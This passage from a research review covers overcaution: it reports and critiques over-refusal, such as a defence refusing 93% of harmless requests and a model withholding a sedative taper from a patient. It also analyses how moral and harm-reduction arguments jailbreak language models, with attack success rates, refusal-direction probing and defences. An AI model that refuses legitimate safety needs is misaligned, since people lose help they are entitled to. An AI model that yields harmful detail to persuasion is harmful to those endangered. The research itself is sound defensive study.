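Claude's advantage over the other models appeared only in the long conversations, where it refused in about half of its replies, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers asked directly, its average harm score was 0.457 out of 5, the third highest of the nine models tested, though all nine scores were low and the differences could be due to chance. The experiment included no harmless conversations, so it can't show how many legitimate users Claude would also have refused.

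The evidence from other attacks is less favorable to Claude. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, ActorAttack succeeded more often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on GPT-4 or Llama-3.1-8B. Claude also seems to have complied most often in the essay experiment. If Nogueira and colleagues ran 60 conversations for each pair of models, as their totals imply, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an essay in about 92 of 180 conversations, compared with about 63 of 360 for Grok and Qwen combined. In Jordan's test, first making a larger request that the model refused raised compliance more on Opus 5 than on any other model.

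Claude models therefore have a good record against several persuasive attacks, but not all. The record also covers many models, so Claude 2's 0% in 2024 is hardly evidence about Opus 5.

### Newer models and their classifiers

No published test appears to give a success rate for harm-reduction, lesser-evil or other moral arguments on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, though one of the developers' long system cards may include such a test under another name. The closest evidence is from tests of other kinds of jailbreak, often on slightly older models.

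Developers now protect their models in at least two ways. They train the model to refuse, and they add classifiers, separate programs that examine a conversation and can block it. An argument can persuade the model but not a classifier. If a classifier blocks the answer, the user gets nothing even though the argument worked on the model. Tests are therefore better at measuring persuasion when classifiers are off, but leaving them on gives a better measure of what users can obtain.

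SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's refusals can depend on its safeguards. The biosecurity group tested versions of the model with different safeguards on requests about evading biological screening. An early version with classifiers off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed the weakness.

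OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the previous model without its production safeguards. In one, attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model passed with a budget of n attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them, so higher scores are better, unlike with an attack success rate. OpenAI found Astra more robust than its earlier models, including against attackers not used in training, but does not separate the results by type of argument.

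In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI says the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this 32.5-point gap may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts, if they were similar to those in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. According to the system card, that set came from attackers told to defeat OpenAI's past models, so older models were bound to do badly on it.

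Franco's June 2026 report is the closest outside test of persuasion on a recent Claude model. Only one of its four attack families is designed to persuade. That family rewords each request once, using authority, role-play or hypotheticals, and has no condition for moral arguments. In two others, PAIR and TAP, an attacking model repeatedly revises its prompts. The fourth disguises requests in fixed ways, such as with ciphers. The report used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if at least two of three judge models classified it as harmful.

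| Attack family | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| PAIR | 8.0% | 4.3% (incomplete run) |
| One-message persuasion | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Franco concludes that attacks which adapt to refusals are the main danger, but those attacks also had many more tries. If each request had been tried with four persuasive prompts, each with a 3.7% chance of working on Opus 4.8, at least one would have succeeded on up to 14% of requests, a higher rate than TAP achieved. The report gives no success rates for requests made without persuasion, so we can't calculate how much persuasion helped.

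It is also unclear whether classifiers helped Fable 5. Franco says the tests did not model production safeguards such as output filters, but both models ran on a hosted service, where some of Anthropic's filters could have been active. The cybersecurity results suggest they were. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5, while its success rates on ethical and social harms were close, at 11.7% and 10.2%. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and says that in most other areas the model responds much as earlier ones did.

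Cybersecurity classifiers can't explain most of the difference in persuasion, though. Excluding the roughly 730 cybersecurity requests, persuasion still succeeded on 3.4% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5. The gap is much narrower for physical safety, the category that includes drugs and self-harm and best suits harm-reduction appeals. In that category, persuasion worked on 15 requests against Opus 4.8 (1.7%) and 9 against Fable 5 (1.0%), a difference that could be due to chance.

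Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will also block some harmless cybersecurity work because it chose a wide safety margin. The classifiers it describes are aimed mainly at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological weapons, so questions about street drugs probably depend more on the model's own judgement. A model can give too much detail even without an obvious attack. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's answers were more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

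## Why the arguments work and what defends against them

A model may give too much detail for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The model may be imitating how people in its training text respond to pressure. Its training may have rewarded helpfulness too much, it may be staying consistent with something it has already said, or moral reasoning may weaken whatever makes it refuse. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

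### Habits learned from human text

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They find it most plausible that models learn social patterns along with language. In textbooks and on social media, people defer to experts, return favours and keep commitments, and a model trained to continue such text learns which responses usually follow which cues. Zeng and colleagues had suggested something similar, noting that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. The count is weak evidence, because people rarely use the word while persuading someone.

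Research on cognitive biases gives the idea better support. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's. They measured 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that pretraining shaped the biases more than the instruction data did.

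Later training still mattered. On a scale from −1 to 1, the paper's scores for three of the biases were all within 0.09 of zero before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, OLMo's score on one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) rose from 0 to 0.53. Pretraining may therefore determine which biases a model is prone to, while fine-tuning brings them out. The experiment did not test refusals, and it isn't obvious that accepting a harm-reduction argument is a bias, since the argument is sometimes right.

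*IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in English and several Indian languages, found that open models were more susceptible in the languages they handle well, such as English and Hindi. This fits the explanation that models respond to arguments as people do, because a model has to understand an argument to respond that way. But the low success rates in other languages were often due to poor fluency, so a model may have failed to give a usable harmful answer even when it didn't refuse.

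Meincke and colleagues also argue that the susceptibility must lie below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion still raised compliance in models that reason before they answer. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can be persuaded during its reasoning as well as before it. All three models also had reasoning switched on, so the study couldn't compare results with and without it.

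### Rewards for helping, and consistency

During fine-tuning, human raters tend to reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues suspect that this also teaches models to give in to social pressure. Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that the rewards favour compliance. They asked 480 people in the United States to play users with innocent or malicious motives and rate different kinds of reply. The participants preferred full answers over every kind of refusal, even when their assigned motive was malicious, so a developer who trained a model only to satisfy its users would train it to comply.

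The researchers also tested six reward models, which score replies in place of people during training. The models ranked a range of replies to 440 requests that look harmful. Two ranked the full answer first whatever motive the user stated, while the other four ranked it lower. Some of these requests are harmless in context, so preferring the full answer isn't always a mistake.

Rewarding a model for helping during training can explain why it leans towards compliance, but it would also raise compliance with requests made without an argument. It can explain why adding an argument raises compliance further only if the argument makes a harmful request resemble the requests for which training rewarded help. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

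The Wharton results on commitment give more direct support to consistency with earlier turns as an explanation. Chua and colleagues explain their own results this way, but they did not run the same conversations without first getting the model to endorse the harmful option. Consistency can't fully explain why lesser-evil appeals work, because the one-sentence conflicts that Liu and colleagues added to requests worked without any earlier turn.

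### What happens inside the model

Chua and colleagues looked for a more specific cause inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model processes text through a stack of 32 layers. At every layer, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and checks whether it passes a threshold. Researchers train it on examples, such as the activations for harmful and harmless requests. If the probe can tell new examples apart at layer 10, the activations at that layer contain information about the difference in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses that information.

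A refusal direction is a single direction in the same space of numbers. Chua and colleagues calculated it at each layer from the average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

where μ is an average vector, and dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1. The refusal reading for any prompt is then h · r, which measures how far its activation vector h points in that direction. They interpret a positive reading as a state of refusal and a negative one as a state of compliance.

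The probes were trained on plain requests and then applied to dilemmas, some with a harmful request inside and some without. In Mistral, the probes classified nearly all the dilemmas as harmful up to layer 8. That share fell sharply between layers 10 and 12 and was close to zero by layer 15, whether or not the dilemma contained a harmful request. The probes still classified about 90% of plain harmful requests as harmful. The same pattern appeared in Llama at slightly earlier layers.

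The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word and added up those for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". For plain harmful requests, the total stayed high. For dilemmas, the total in Llama rose at first and was then low from layer 16 to layer 30, while in Mistral it was elevated at layers 10 to 14 and almost zero by layer 20.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm early and that moral reasoning then suppresses the signal. The signal clearly drops, but it is doubtful that the models detect harm early. Harmless dilemmas seem to have set off the early probes too, and Chua and colleagues write in the heading for this result that models detect the framing and not the underlying harm. In another test, detectors trained on early layers scored only 0.09 to 0.20 out of 1 on four other kinds of jailbreak, compared with 0.62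 to 0.77 for layers 20 to 24. The experiment also doesn't show that moral reasoning causes the drop, because it didn't include long stories without a moral choice.

In successful jailbreaks, both models also had a strong refusal reading at the final layer but still gave the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues say that the middle layers determine the model's words before the safety signal returns. But these models generate each word from the final layer's output, so a real refusal signal there should have produced a refusal.

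*HARC* (2026), a study of how models represent harmful requests, distinguishes a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two diverge most in the late layers. Chua and colleagues derived their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so their reading in those layers may reflect harmfulness rather than refusal. If so, the model could represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *HARC* found the same separation in five model families and proposes that some jailbreaks exploit it.

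A stronger test would be to restore the refusal signal while the model reads a dilemma and check whether it starts to refuse. Without that test, researchers can't rule out that the loss of the signal is a by-product of whatever makes the model comply, rather than the cause.

The results may not carry over to current models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are small models from 2024 and 2023, and they differ from each other. As the conversations went on, the refusal reading in Mistral's later layers gradually moved from refusal towards compliance, which fits the consistency explanation, but the reading in Llama's middle layers rose before it dropped. The dilemmas also worked far less often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, so those models must handle them differently in most cases. Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, which gives a lost signal many chances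 to return. Only the developers of the leading closed models can examine those models' internals.

### Changing the message before the model answers

Some defences alter the model's input without changing the model. Zeng and colleagues tested several against their persuasive prompts, and used MT-bench, which scores answers out of 10, to measure how much the defences worsened the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

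| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-bench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrasing the message | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Breaking words into unusual pieces | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

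Rephrasing the prompts cut the attacks' success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to only 60%, probably because rewording leaves the argument intact. Five methods for detecting attacks, most of which make random changes to the text, left the success rate on GPT-4 at 80% or more. Such methods suit attacks that depend on an exact string of characters.

The trained summarizer worked best because it reduces the message to its core request, which the model would refuse anyway. However, it lowered the model's MT-bench score by more than two points. The test may also have been easy, since the summarizer's training data included prompts from the same attack method and the attackers did not adapt to it. With harm-reduction appeals, the summary removes true reasons along with false ones, so a nurse and an impostor would get the same reply, even where the nurse's explanation should have changed it.

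Instructing the model to resist persuasion takes much less work. The developer adds the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. On GPT-3.5, it also cut the success rate of GCG, a jailbreak that adds gibberish to the end of a prompt, from 86% to zero. Zeng and colleagues take this as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

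Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give reason to take that explanation seriously. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, using a method from psychology that separates good judgement from mere caution. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones it refuses, then

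d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

More explicit system prompts mainly lowered c, which fell on average from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with prompts that also included instructions for doubtful cases. Average d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be due to chance. A model whose values changed by exactly these amounts would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests to refusing 80%, and from refusing 4.6% of safe requests to refusing 5.8%.

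The experiment did not add persuasion to the requests and used only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three most advanced models, so it doesn't directly test the instruction that Zeng and colleagues used. But it does show a gap in their results. MT-bench consists of ordinary tasks, so a model could keep a high score on it while refusing many more harmless questions about drugs or self-harm.

### Training a model to discuss a dilemma without helping

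Filters and reminders give some protection against lesser-evil dilemmas. Chua and colleagues tested three defences on four models, with 50 requests each. The attack's average success rate was 60% without a defence, 55% with random changes to characters, 46% with a reminder to act responsibly, and 21% with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta. They did not report how many harmless requests each defence blocked.

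Their own defence, ERR (Ethical Reasoning Robustness), trains the model to respond in two ways. It helps as usual if a request is harmless. If acting on the request would cause harm, it analyses the moral question without endorsing the act or giving usable steps. A small classifier reads the activations at layer 12 and outputs a number g, from 0 to 1, for how likely the request is to be harmful. From layer 16 onwards, g controls how strongly a set of added weights changes the model's calculations:

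output = W₀x + (g + ε) × A(x)

Here x is the input to a layer, W₀ holds the original weights, A is the learned adjustment, and ε is a small constant. If g and ε are both zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Chua and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so the adjustment never switches off completely.

The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. PHTest and FalseReject contain harmless requests that sound harmful, so their figures are over-refusal rates. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects.

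| Defence | Dilemma attacks that succeed | PHTest refusals | FalseReject refusals | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 73% | 4% | 37% | 64% |
| RepBend | 20% | 2% | 22% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13% | 58% | 93% | 53% |
| ERR | 1% | 27% | 60% | 56% |
| ERR with multi-turn training data | 0% | 3% | 19% | 51% |

Circuit Breakers trains a model so that internal patterns linked to harmful content lead to incoherent output. It stopped most of the dilemmas, but the model refused 93% of the harmless requests in FalseReject. ERR stopped nearly all of the dilemmas with less over-refusal. Adding whole conversations to ERR's training data brought over-refusal down to or below the original level, but left the MMLU score ten points below where it started. RepBend, which pushes the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests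 apart, blocked fewer attacks but barely worsened over-refusal or the MMLU score.

Asking the model to reason step by step did not clearly help. The jailbreak success rate rose from 66% to 73% on Llama and fell from 44% to 36% on Mistral, but each figure is based on 100 requests, so either change could be due to chance. This comes close to comparing the same model with and without reasoning, although prompting a small model to reason is a poor substitute for training it to.

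The 1% and 0% for ERR probably overstate how well it works, because Chua and colleagues trained it on dilemmas they made with the same method as the attack. StrongREJECT supplied the test requests, and one appendix also lists it as a source of training requests, though another appendix leaves it out. If the training data did include it, ERR may have learned some of the test requests. ERR also reduced the success rate of one-message persuasion from 20% to zero and of a disguised-request attack from 23% to zero. It therefore learned something beyond dilemmas, but these results may also be too good if it was trained on the test requests.

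The effect on general ability is also uncertain. The MMLU score should hardly have changed if the classifier's output stayed close to zero on exam questions. The score fell, so either the classifier reacted to some harmless questions or part of the fall is noise, since the test used only 100 questions. On Mistral, ERR raised the MMLU score from 49% to 56% but lowered a coding score from 66% to 52.4%.

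ERR is supposed to preserve the ability to help with legitimate dilemmas, but none of the tests measures this. According to the appendix, the harmless training examples came from a general collection of instructions. If few of them were dilemmas, the classifier may have learned to recognise the dilemma format rather than the harm. In that case, ERR could respond to a legitimate dilemma with its fallback, a discussion of the ethics, which would still be useful to a philosophy student but could be of little help to a clinician who needs to decide what to do tonight.

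### Judging the answer instead of the user

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, makes the content of the answer the main test of safety. In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational content, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the model produced its own replies and received a reward for each one:

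reward = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the reply follows OpenAI's policy and 0 if it seriously violates that policy. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked or serves the user's wider interests in some other way.

Suppose someone asks for a dangerous procedure. With invented numbers, a full answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with warnings scores h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

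Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer than the other on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe on openly malicious requests, though slightly less safe on those about illegal acts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but they differ in many ways besides safety training.

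The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In a separate check, people who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe and 87% of the other experimental model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

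### Whether the story still has to be true

None of these tests isolates a harm-reduction appeal, so the effect of safe-completion training on such appeals has to be inferred from its design. The training should make the truth of the user's story matter less, and so leave little to gain from lying, because the model judges its own answer instead of the user. Judging the user requires an estimate of how likely the harmful act is without the model's help, which the model usually has no way to make. It can assess whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. By that standard, it can provide a list of overdose signs but not a recipe for making the drug, whether or not the sender is really an outreach worker.

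The user's story still matters, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse if a user states a clear intent to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. A malicious user can avoid this rule by not stating their intent, while an honest user who says that a dangerous act is going to happen anyway may trigger it by accident, depending on how the model interprets "intent for harm".

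A sympathetic story could also make a scorer more lenient, since both reward scores depend partly on the user's message. The policy's test itself allows a counterfactual appeal, because a user can argue that providing information available everywhere doesn't make anything easier.

The same detail, such as a maximum dose, can protect one person and help another do harm. A policy based only on the answer has to treat both people alike, so any limit on what a liar can get also applies to an honest person.

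### People with real safety needs

The main objection to making models stricter is that refusals deny advice to people who need it to stay safe. The over-refusal figures for Circuit Breakers show how bad this problem can get. A developer who measured only the success rate of attacks would count that model as a clear improvement.

Supporters of safe completion reply that a partial answer can serve most of these people. Zheng and colleagues found that replies with general information but no actionable detail lowered participants' ratings of the model less than half as much as a flat refusal did. This held for both innocent and malicious motives. Yet the nine models they examined gave such replies less often than other kinds of refusal, and reward models often ranked these replies last. When Gupta and Tanwisuth used system prompts to tell models to offer safe alternatives, the share of replies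 that did so rose only from 2.8% to 6.8%.

The user study measured satisfaction, not safety, and its participants were acting out a motive with nothing at stake. Its partial answers were also deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. That may please a participant in an experiment, but someone about to take a risk could mistake such an answer for a complete one. OpenAI's version is more open about what it withholds. In the paper's pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 explicitly declines to give the specifications and refers the user to safety standards and licensed professionals.

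Partial answers work best when a model can give the safety information without the dangerous details. They are less useful when the user needs those details to stay safe, as with the schedule for reducing a sedative that Claude Opus 4.6 withheld from the patient in Gringras's test.
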